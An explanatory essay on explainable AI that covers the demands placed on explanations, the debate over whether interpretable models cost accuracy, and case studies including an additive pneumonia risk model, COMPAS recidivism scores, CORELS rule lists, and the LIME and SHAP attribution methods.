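# What explanations of AI systems should be like, and whether they cost performance

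## Four demands on explanations and the question of cost

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems do. The need comes from how engineers build those systems. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a model, which is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, until its outputs fit a large set of past cases. Nobody writes down the rules for judging, say, a loan application. The model may predict well even though nobody, including its makers, can follow how it gets from input to output. Researchers call such a model a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret.

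People wanted explanations of AI systems before the present methods existed. The expert systems of the 1980s reasoned in explicit logical steps, which their designers could print out as a kind of explanation, though users often found the printouts unhelpful. Learned models, which have no readable steps to print, then replaced these systems.

Four demands recur in the more recent literature: an explanation should reflect the model that made the decision, allow follow-up questions and corrections, be understandable to non-specialists, and rest on causes rather than correlations. No single author listed all four, and the people who argued for them had different concerns. An invented case makes the demands easier to tell apart.

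A bank uses a learned model to screen loan applications, and the model refuses one. The bank tells the applicant that she was refused because she has changed jobs too often. That explanation came from a separate program built to imitate the model. It does not reflect the model, which uses late payments and has no data on jobs. The program still predicts the model's refusals well because, in the bank's files, people who change jobs often also tend to pay late.

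Suppose instead that the letter gives the true factor, late payments, in plain words. The applicant knows that two of the three late payments belong to someone else with her name. She wants to know what the model would have decided without those two, and to have the record corrected. The letter is accurate and readable, but she has nobody to ask and no way to rerun the case.

Or the bank sends her all 400 inputs, the formula that combines them, and software for repeating the calculation. An analyst could work out from this what went wrong, but she cannot.

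Finally, suppose the bank tells her, correctly and briefly, that the model marked her down because she had lived at her address for only eleven months, and gives her a telephone number for questions. She wrongly concludes that staying put will make her a safer borrower. In the bank's records, short stays go along with irregular work, which leads to missed payments. The explanation is true of the model, but she learns nothing from it about the causes of default.

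### What the demands mean and who made them

Rudin is most concerned with the demand that an explanation reflect the model. She objects that many so-called explanations are separate models that copy a black box's outputs but may reach them differently, as in the letter about job changes. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed. Rudin's remedy is the inherently interpretable model, whose structure serves as the explanation, such as a scorecard that adds or subtracts a few points for each answer. She declines to give an all-purpose definition of such models because what people can follow varies from field to field. Designers usually constrain the model's form, for instance by allowing only a few inputs or by requiring that the predicted risk never fall as a certain input rises.

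The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which is produced after training for a model that wasn't designed for people to understand. One common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output, for example, "You would have got the loan if you had $3,000 less debt."

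For this demand, an explanation is model-specific if it depends on how this particular model works and would change if the workings changed. Engineers also apply the word to methods. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a checklist for describing explanation methods, call a method model-specific if it applies to only one type of model, such as decision trees, and model-agnostic if it works with any. This classification has little bearing on whether the resulting explanation is model-specific in the first sense. A model-agnostic method looks only at inputs and outputs, but if it finds a counterfactual by trying out altered applications, the result is exactly true of the model it queried. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, count this in favour of counterfactuals. Conversely, a method that uses a network's internal numbers might still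 produce much the same picture for two networks that work quite differently.

Any explanation of a very complex model leaves things out, so users need a way to check that nothing important is missing before they trust it. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, argue that users should be able to explore further by interacting with the system. After a first explanation, a user could ask why the model did not choose some other output, request more detail about one group of cases, see the training examples that most influenced the decision, edit the input and watch the result, or correct the model itself. Their example of editing the input is a person who points out that one of the drunk-driving offences on the record was overturned.

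Mittelstadt and colleagues want interaction for a more political reason. They see an explanation of a decision about a person as part of an argument over whether the decision was justified, and an argument needs two sides. They therefore call for interactive methods that make decisions easier to contest. Researchers disagree about what counts as interactive. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, complain that many tools let people choose among charts but keep the content of each explanation fixed. Their own prototype, Glass-Box, explains loan decisions by voice. It answers "Why?" with the shortest counterfactual it can find. The user can then forbid it to mention a feature, require it to use one, or ask her own "What if?" question. A later proposal, the explanation game, describes this kind of exchange mathematically.

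Intelligibility is the demand with the longest research behind it, most of it from outside computer science. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, because he thought that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. The experts who understand a model best, he argued, are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He drew four findings from the survey:

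- People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken.
- They rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and settle for one or two causes selected from very many.
- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities.
- They explain things to each other socially, usually in conversation, and fit what they say to what they think the listener already believes.

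A good answer depends on the unspoken alternative the person has in mind. Weld and Bansal imagine a person asking why an image recogniser labelled a picture an indigo bunting, which is a blue bird. "Because it is blue" is a good answer if the person expected a chickadee. If the person wondered why the program did not see a pair of denim pants, the answer should mention wings and a beak.

Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in an input would change the output, and can reliably modify that response. Much of this carries over to explanations. The refused applicant has understood her explanation if she can say which of two changes to her application would have got her the loan. This is a stricter and better test than asking readers whether they liked an explanation. It is easier to meet than simulatability, which requires a person to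 predict the output itself. It also makes intelligibility depend on the reader. An explanation of a diagnosis that suits a doctor may be useless to the patient's family, so Sokol and Flach ask the makers of each method to state its intended audience.

The demand for causes draws on the same philosophical tradition. In the account that Miller traces through David Hume and David Lewis, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Miller adds that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with an underlying cause. For example, an applicant who is told "Most people with your profile are refused" would still want to know why.

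Rudin separates understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and causal claims divide the same way. The applicant's short stay at her address lowered her score in the model, which anyone with access to the model can check by changing that input and holding the others fixed. Running the model can't show whether a longer stay would make her more likely to repay, because that is a question about the world. An explanation is causally grounded if its claims hold when someone deliberately changes something, and it should be clear whether that something is in the model or in the world.

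The two are easy to confuse because models learn correlations. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a simple model that relates flu risk to vaccination. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. A reader who took the weight for the vaccine's effect could get even the direction of that effect wrong. In the fact sheets, Sokol and Flach write that most explanations are not causal and that the people who produce them should warn users of this. They call advice actionable if following it would change the model's output, which is a weaker requirement than being causal. Karimi has argued that an applicant who wants to act on such advice also needs to know how her actions would affect the world.

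### Where the demands conflict

One explanation is unlikely to meet all four demands. Weld and Bansal think that two of them, ease of understanding and faithfulness, almost always conflict. A complete trace of a prediction by a neural network with millions of units would be faithful but far too long to understand, and any shortening would make it less faithful. The demand for causes makes this worse, because a complete causal account has no natural end. Miller notes that the causes of a physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops.

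Contrastive questions partly resolve this conflict. *Explainable AI* (2017), a short paper that summarises this research for computer scientists, reports the philosophical argument that such a question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because only the difference between the two cases matters. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her but accepted her brother, "he has no late payments" may be short, true and sufficient. But a regulator could not learn from that answer how the model treats everyone else. The conflict is therefore much greater for someone who wants to understand the whole model than for someone asking about one decision.

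Even then, a short answer can mislead a reader who applies it to cases it does not cover. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified explanations with Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know these limits, but the recipient of a simplified explanation usually does not know where it fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a trade-off between how simple the approximation is, how accurate it is, and how wide a range of cases it covers.

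Other conflicts are less obvious. People tend to prefer simple explanations even when a more complicated one is more likely to be true, so a designer who tries to satisfy users may end up with less faithful explanations. Lipton warns that developers could in this way, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading explanations. Sokol and Flach point out that interaction also carries risks, because a user who can ask unlimited questions can extract parts of a proprietary model or learn how to game it. A bank therefore has a reason to limit how many questions it answers.

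### DARPA's chart and three positions on cost

These conflicts are among the demands themselves, but the better-known dispute is about whether meeting the demands makes a model perform worse. The most familiar image of that dispute comes from DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, which presented a programme on explainable AI to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016. The slide deck, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), describes a user who depends on a system's recommendations and wants to know why it did something, why it did not do something else, when to trust it and how to correct it. Correction was a low priority in the plan, qualified with "perhaps" in the list of aims and counted as "extra credit" in the evaluation.

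Gunning's chart plots prediction accuracy against explainability for the learning techniques then in use. Deep learning (neural networks with many layers) is at the accurate and unexplainable end, and decision trees (chains of simple questions) are at the other. The programme started in May 2017 with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. It aimed to break the pattern in the chart with three strategies: altering deep learning so that it learns more explainable features, improving models that are interpretable from the start, and inferring an explainable model from the behaviour of a black box. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) still wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

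Rudin criticized DARPA for the chart, although the slides are labeled "notional". She pointed out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also questioned whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018. She is right that the chart is not evidence of a trade-off, but a trade-off may still exist. Only comparisons on real problems can show whether it does, and the answer may differ between problems.

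Rudin argues that interpretable models usually perform as well as black boxes. She is careful to say only that a *necessary* trade-off is a myth. She is most confident about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of late payments. There she expects little difference between simple and complex methods once the data is well prepared. She also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because an analyst who can see what a model is doing will notice faults in the data, repair them and train again. A one-off contest on a fixed dataset misses this gain. For images, she says only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing performance. She allows that some high-stakes field might need a complete black box, though she had not come across one.

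Another position is that explanations need not reduce predictive performance, because they can be produced after the model has made its decision. Lipton counts this as an advantage of post hoc methods. People also explain their decisions in words, and the process that produces the words may differ from the one that made the decision. Lipton acknowledges that this comparison is not entirely reassuring, since people have given respectable reasons for discriminatory admissions decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues also see promise in post hoc explanation, provided that it is contrastive and open to challenge. For defenders of this position, the risk is unfaithful explanations rather than lower accuracy.

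Weld and Bansal think performance and intelligibility conflict only for some kinds of data. When a model has a moderate number of inputs that people understand, they think a designer can have both. With thousands or millions of inputs, as in images, sound and text, they expect performance requirements to force the use of inscrutable models, and post hoc explanation may then be the only way to make sense of them. Rudin largely agrees with them about tables with meaningful columns. They differ over images and text, and over whether an explanation added afterwards is good enough when the stakes are high.

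Lipton adds that a simple model sometimes matches a complex one's accuracy only because experts have reworked its inputs so heavily that they no longer mean anything to a reader. Such a model avoids a loss of accuracy but is harder to interpret.

### What "performance" can mean

Most of this dispute is about predictive accuracy, which researchers measure on cases held back from training. But an interpretable model could also require more training compute, the amount of calculation needed to produce a model. If it matches a black box in accuracy but needs ten times the compute to train, a table of accuracy results won't show the difference. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets have an entry for computation, but it covers generating explanations, not training the model.

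A third measure, which DARPA's evaluation plan included, is the quality of the decision that a person and a model reach together. Gunning and Aha describe experiments in which people perform a task with a system's explanations, without them, with only part of them, and with a conventional system that offers none. A slightly less accurate model could score higher on this measure if its users catch more of its mistakes. Persuasive explanations could also make an accurate model score lower than it would with no explanation. Weld and Bansal cite psychological research that found that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true, and this would apply to the model's errors too.

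## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read and correct

In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which costs less and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay. Neural networks made the best predictions, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why and then revisit one of the project's datasets with a model that people can read.

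The networks did much better on another of the project's datasets, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input one fixed weight. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The project also tried a program that learned explicit rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk fell below the average.

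The records therefore showed how often asthmatics die when they get intensive care, but the hospital needed to know how often they would die if it sent them home. If the hospital had used a model trained on these records to decide admissions, it could have turned away the patients whom intensive care had been saving.

Caruana and colleagues are certain that the networks had learned the same pattern, though they report no test of this. They could have run a network twice on the same patient, once with asthma and once without. Such a post hoc test could have revealed the asthma problem without a readable model, but nobody knew what else to test for. The researchers could have repaired the asthma problem, for example by retraining without asthmatics, but they worried that the networks, which were more accurate than the rules, might have found other patterns that the rules had missed. If pregnant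 women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in a single weight that anyone could find and change.

### A model made of curves

The 2015 model belongs to a family called generalized additive models (GAMs). A GAM has one curve for each input, reads a value off each curve and adds the values up:

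log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and x₁ to xₙ are the patient's inputs, such as age and temperature. The left side is the log odds, a rescaling of p that keeps the probability between 0 and 1 for any sum on the right. β₀ is the baseline, and each f is a curve that turns one input into an amount added to or subtracted from it. A GAM's curves can bend, and logistic regression is the special case in which they are all straight lines. In the pneumonia model, risk is flat until the age of 50, climbs steeply between 66 and 90 and then levels off.

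Separate curves cannot express an effect that depends on a second input. Among the pneumonia patients with cancer, for instance, the youngest had the highest predicted risk, while among the others risk rose with age. An extension called GA2M adds terms for selected pairs of inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢⱼ is a surface over two inputs, which a reader sees as a heat map.

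Boosting fits the curves. Every curve starts flat, so all patients get the baseline risk. The program then takes one input, say age, and uses it alone to fit a very small decision tree to the remaining errors. The tree has only a step or two, such as "somewhat higher above 67". The program adds a fraction of that tree to the age curve, then does the same for the next input, using the errors that are left. After many rounds, the trees for age add up to one staircase-shaped curve. Because each tree uses only one input, the result is still a GAM, however many trees it contains.

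To build a GA2M, the program fits the curves first, then ranks every possible pair of features by how much of the remaining error the pair would explain, and keeps the best. The pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 pairs. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which also gave them error bars for each curve. Models of this kind are now called explainable boosting machines (EBMs), and the free software package InterpretML builds them.

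A worked example shows how a prediction comes about. The patient and the points below are invented, and all inputs not listed contribute nothing.

| Item | Points (log odds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a risk of about 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 |
| Respiration rate 40 | +0.45 |
| High blood urea nitrogen (a possible sign of kidney damage) | +0.40 |
| Temperature 38 °C | −0.05 |
| History of asthma | −0.30 |
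| Age and respiration rate together | +0.10 |
| **Total** | **−1.40** |

The probability of death is 1 / (1 + exp(1.40)), or about 20%. The rows are the whole calculation, so the explanation is faithful by construction. It is also model-specific, because a different model would have different rows. A doctor who reads the rows will notice that asthma lowers the patient's predicted risk.

### What it cost in accuracy

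The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 inputs for each. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 of the patients and tested on the rest. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, a much larger problem with 3,956 inputs and almost 200,000 patients to train on. The table gives the AUC of each method, rounded to three decimal places. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees into a model that nobody can read.

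| Method | Can people read it? | Deaths from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable models lost no meaningful accuracy on either problem. But the gaps on the pneumonia data are small and the table has no margins of error, so the GA2M's first place there is only weak evidence that it is better than the tree methods. The table leaves out the withheld neural networks. Caruana and colleagues put the networks' lead over logistic regression on this dataset at about 0.02, which would place them roughly level with the GA2M. On other tabular datasets, EBMs are sometimes slightly less accurate than boosted trees.

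Part of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression comes from fitting curves to continuous inputs. For logistic regression, medical experts had cut each of these inputs into ranges by hand, with ten ranges for age. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead.

Training did take longer. The readmission model needed two to three days on ten computers. On smaller problems the difference hardly matters. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that, on a laptop, an EBM typically took about four seconds to fit and boosted trees took half a second or less.

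### Correcting a curve

Like the earlier models, the GA2M predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Its curves also showed two suspicious patterns that the 1990s project had missed, with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowering the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, these patients get more care and get it sooner.

Other oddities came from how hospitals kept records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 because the data contained no values in that range. Someone had entered all normal heart rates as zero, which covered 91% of patients. The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The jump at 86 might reflect doctors treating very old patients differently, or it might be noise. Caruana and colleagues assume that boosted trees contain similar jumps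 that nobody can see.

An expert who distrusts a curve can delete it. Without the asthma row, the invented patient's total rises to −1.10 and her risk to 25%. The model needs no retraining, and deleting a curve does not push predictions up or down overall, because the fitting centres every curve on zero. The expert can also redraw the curve. If asthma adds 0.30 instead of subtracting it, the patient's risk becomes 31%.

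The figure of 0.30 would have to come from the expert's judgement, because the records contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to estimate it. Deleting the curve avoids the guess but treats asthma as irrelevant, which still understates the danger. The usual accuracy test can't show whether either change makes the model safer, because the test patients come from the same hospitals and received the same care. A corrected model may well score slightly worse on them while being safer to use.

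Deleting the asthma curve may not remove the whole error, because the data also includes related inputs such as wheezing. If asthmatics wheeze more than other patients, the wheezing curve may also reflect the benefit of intensive care. Retraining without the asthma input could make this worse, since other curves would then reflect more of that benefit. Weld and Bansal suggest instead adding an input that records whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. After retraining, the asthma curve would probably show a raised risk. This is a better repair than redrawing the curve, but someone has to guess the cause and then collect the data.

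When inputs overlap, the way the model divides points between them is partly arbitrary. For one patient in the readmission data with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever (0.31 points), in the last twelve months (0.30), in the last six (0.28) and in the last three (0.21). A stay last month counts towards all four, so the fitting could have moved points from one curve to another with little effect on the predictions. If two inputs are always equal, adding any curve to f₁ and subtracting it from f₂ leaves every prediction unchanged. The plots therefore describe exactly how this model uses each input, but an equally accurate model might have quite different plots.

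For the same reason, the curves are causally grounded only as claims about the model. They do not show what asthma does to a person with pneumonia, though Caruana and colleagues warn that readers will be tempted to think so. Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, give a similar warning about an additive model built from simple cutoffs. In liver disease data, their method picked out patients with bilirubin above 5.94 milligrams per decilitre, although the normal range ends at 1.2. The method searches for groups in which advanced disease is common, so the cutoff is useless for diagnosis. Working out the effects of treatment would require assumptions about how the variables cause one another, the kind specified in a structural causal model.

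### Who can read such a model?

Caruana and colleagues report no test of whether doctors could read the plots. The pneumonia model has 56 of them, which an expert with patience could study one by one. The readmission model has more than 4,000, so the researchers list only the largest contributions for each patient, which makes the explanation readable but incomplete. For the patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top six contributions add up to about 1.5 points, but getting there from the average risk of 8.9% takes about 5, so the list leaves out most of the reason for the prediction.

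Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a simpler kind of model on 3,800 laypeople in four experiments. The model was a linear regression, in effect a GAM with straight lines, that predicted the prices of New York apartments. In the first experiment, they split 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model, with either two or eight inputs and its formula either shown or hidden, and the fifth had none. The researchers built the two-input and eight-input models to give the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so that only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

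People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best, with an average error of $132,000. Those who saw the eight-input formula did worst, at $261,000. The groups with hidden formulas were in between, at $206,000 and $239,000. So a visible formula helped people anticipate the model, but only when it was short. Seeing the formula did not make people follow the model's predictions more closely, although they would have done better to follow them on ordinary apartments.

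The researchers also included an apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced the apartment. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national median, gave the same result. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and in the fourth when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The formula probably gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the bathrooms.

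This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to show a formula beside every case and rely on users to catch the errors. It matters less for the pneumonia model, because experts found its faults by studying the curves without time pressure, before anyone had used it on a patient.

Data scientists do work of that second kind, and *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2020) tested how well they do it. The researchers planted faults in census data on income. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, which produced a spike in the age curve. This fault resembles the zeros in the heart-rate data. Eleven data scientists then explored a model of the data. Six had a GAM, and five had boosted trees with SHAP, a popular post hoc method that produces feature attributions.

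On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared. Only four of the eleven questioned the spike at 38, and three noticed that two inputs contained the same information. One GAM user said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Yet the participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience gave even worse results. Asked what the score axis measured on the plots for single inputs, 1.9% described it accurately, another 7.5% were partly right, and nearly half were wrong. These figures combine GAM and SHAP users, but the GAM users read their plots more accurately and with less mental effort, which counts in favour of the readable model.

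About half of the participants saw scrambled plots, in which the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones seemed to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the real plots. People with more experience of machine learning were more reluctant.

In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built an interactive viewer for additive models and tried it with eleven professional data scientists. The participants adapted their explanations to the audience and often had to choose between simplicity and completeness. One wanted a tool that could answer follow-up questions, and other researchers have since connected additive models to chat assistants.

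The pairwise terms that make a GA2M more accurate also make it harder to read. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day appears in one curve and seven heat maps, so no single plot shows its effect. *Interpretability-by-Design* proposes replacing the heat maps with several curves per input, such as one for working days and one for days off. On the rental data, the typical error was about 100 rentals for a plain GAM, 62 for the new model, 55 for a GA2M and 39 for boosted trees, so the more accurate models were also harder to read in this case.

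In a test, 25 people answered 54% of questions correctly using the new curves and 34% using the GA2M's plots. Everyone saw the new curves first, after a practice session, and had no practice session for the GA2M's plots, so the comparison favours the new model. The low score on the GA2M's plots is still a concern, because even the 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning scored only 31% on them.

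## Recidivism scores and image heat maps: does the explanation depend on the model?

The pneumonia model's curves are the model itself, so they can't be inaccurate descriptions of it. Most systems have no such curves, so someone has to explain the system afterwards, often from the outside, and the explanation may describe something other than the model.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that American courts were using widely in 2018 to help decide on bail and parole. It rates defendants' risk of recidivism, or committing another crime, from 1 to 10. Northpointe, now called Equivant, keeps the formula secret. According to the company's documentation, the formula turns 137 questionnaire items into a few subscales, such as criminal involvement and substance abuse, and adds these to the defendant's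 age with fixed weights. COMPAS is therefore a black box only because it is secret, and Rudin points out that people could read the formula if the company published it.

### A substitute for a secret formula

An outsider who wants to explain such a score can collect many people's scores and public records, fit a simple formula that predicts the scores from the records, and interpret the formula's weights as the reasons for the scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica did this with data from Broward County, Florida. Its substitute model was a logistic regression that included age, criminal history and race. The weight on race was large, and ProPublica concluded that black defendants got higher scores than otherwise similar white defendants.

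Rudin's objection to substitute models applies here. Suppose a formula calculates a score only from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the American data. A substitute model based on race would predict many of the scores correctly. It could then produce the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the formula never used race. Rudin would call such a model a summary of predictions. It shows how the scores vary with race, but not how the formula produces them.

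To see whether this had happened with COMPAS, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) tried to reconstruct part of the formula. It looked at the lowest score at each age, because people with these scores usually had no criminal history, so their scores should show what age contributes by itself. If the documentation was right, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve. The unrounded general score fell by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50.

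ProPublica's regression assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score. A straight line gives the youngest defendants too low a score, and black defendants in the county's data tended to be younger. The regression could therefore improve its fit by adding points for race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve and trained four kinds of model to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. The best model had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. Including race improved all four models slightly, and they conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

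This undermines ProPublica's inference about the formula but does not prove the opposite. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drugs, and they could not account for much of the remaining score. Only the company could check their reconstruction. ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. That finding comes from comparing scores with later arrests, so it doesn't depend on any explanation of the formula.

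The secrecy also prevented corrections. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed an error in his COMPAS form only after the authorities had denied him parole. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Like the loan applicant with someone else's late payments, he could not have his case rerun.

### Three rules that match COMPAS

Nobody would need a substitute for COMPAS if a readable model could do the same job. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for one with a program called CORELS. From the Broward County data it learned this list, which a reader applies from the top, stopping at the first rule that fits:

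- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- If the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The constant λ is the penalty added to the total for each rule. At the value used here, 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces error by at least half a percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try each one, so the program takes the opening rules of a list and calculates the lowest total that any list starting with them could reach. If that total is worse than that of the best list so far, the program discards all the lists with that opening at once. When it finishes, it has proved that no better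 list exists among those it could build.

Over ten splits of the data, the lists had a mean accuracy of 66.5% on people they had not been trained on, and COMPAS had 66.0%. The lists differed slightly from split to split. The difference in accuracy is much smaller than the variation between splits, so the two are about equally accurate, and each misclassifies about a third of people. This is a single dataset, so other comparisons are needed to establish how often readable models do as well as complex ones.

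The lists did not use race, but their errors had much the same racial gap as those of COMPAS. When Angelino and colleagues offered race as an input, none of the best lists included it. The lists are short enough for a reader to see where the gap may come from. Black defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 prior offences on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. People can then argue about whether a court should count prior offences in this way, which they could not do with COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues warn that the rules only predict, and caution against reading them as causes of crime or basing policy on them.

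### LIME and SHAP

ProPublica had an archive of COMPAS scores but could not run the model on new cases. Someone who can run a model can learn much more about it by changing an input and seeing how the output changes. Two popular model-agnostic methods, LIME and SHAP, work this way.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It also builds a substitute model, but only for cases close to the one it is explaining. To explain why a classifier assigned an email to a category, LIME works as follows:

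1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the email, each with some words deleted at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear formula with only a few words, say ten, to the weighted outputs.
5. It reports those words and their weights as the explanation.

For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. In symbols, it chooses the explanation g that minimises

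L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the classifier, x is the original email, z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of words still in that copy. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z gets less like x, so L is the error of the explanation near x. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which in this case rules out any explanation with more than the permitted number of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a pattern peculiar to this collection that would be useless elsewhere.

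A LIME explanation depends on which copies the program happens to draw and on how quickly the weights shrink. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that LIME itself introduces.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the person's features. The rule comes from game theory, where Shapley values are used to divide a team's winnings among its members.

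Suppose a model gives a 19-year-old man with five prior offences an 80% risk of arrest. The table shows the average prediction when the calculation uses only some of these facts. The numbers are invented.

| Known facts | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Age only | 40% |
| Prior offences only | 50% |
| Both | 80% |

If age comes first, it adds 20 points and the offences then add 40. If the offences come first, they add 30 points and age adds another 30. SHAP averages over the two orders, so age gets 25 points and the offences get 35. Together they make up the 60 points between the average of 20% and the prediction of 80%.

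For M features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. With two features, both fractions are ½, which gives the averages above. Thirty features form more than a billion sets, so programs estimate the scores from a sample. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME produces Shapley values with a particular choice of weights. They also prove that only Shapley values have three properties they consider desirable: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

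v(S) is difficult to calculate because most models can't run with missing features, so the unknown ones have to be filled in somehow. The choice of how to do this can bring back the problem with ProPublica's substitute. For example, a model might use only prior offences and predict 60% for people with many and 20% for people with few. If 70% of people in one racial group have many offences and 30% do in another group of equal size, the average prediction overall is 40%.

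For a member of the first group with many offences, knowing only his race raises the expected prediction by 8 points, to 48%, because his group tends to have more offences. Once his offences are known, race adds nothing. Race therefore gets a score of 4 points, the average of 8 and 0, even though the model doesn't use it. If the calculation instead fills in the offences from people of both groups, race gets a score of zero, which matches how the model works.

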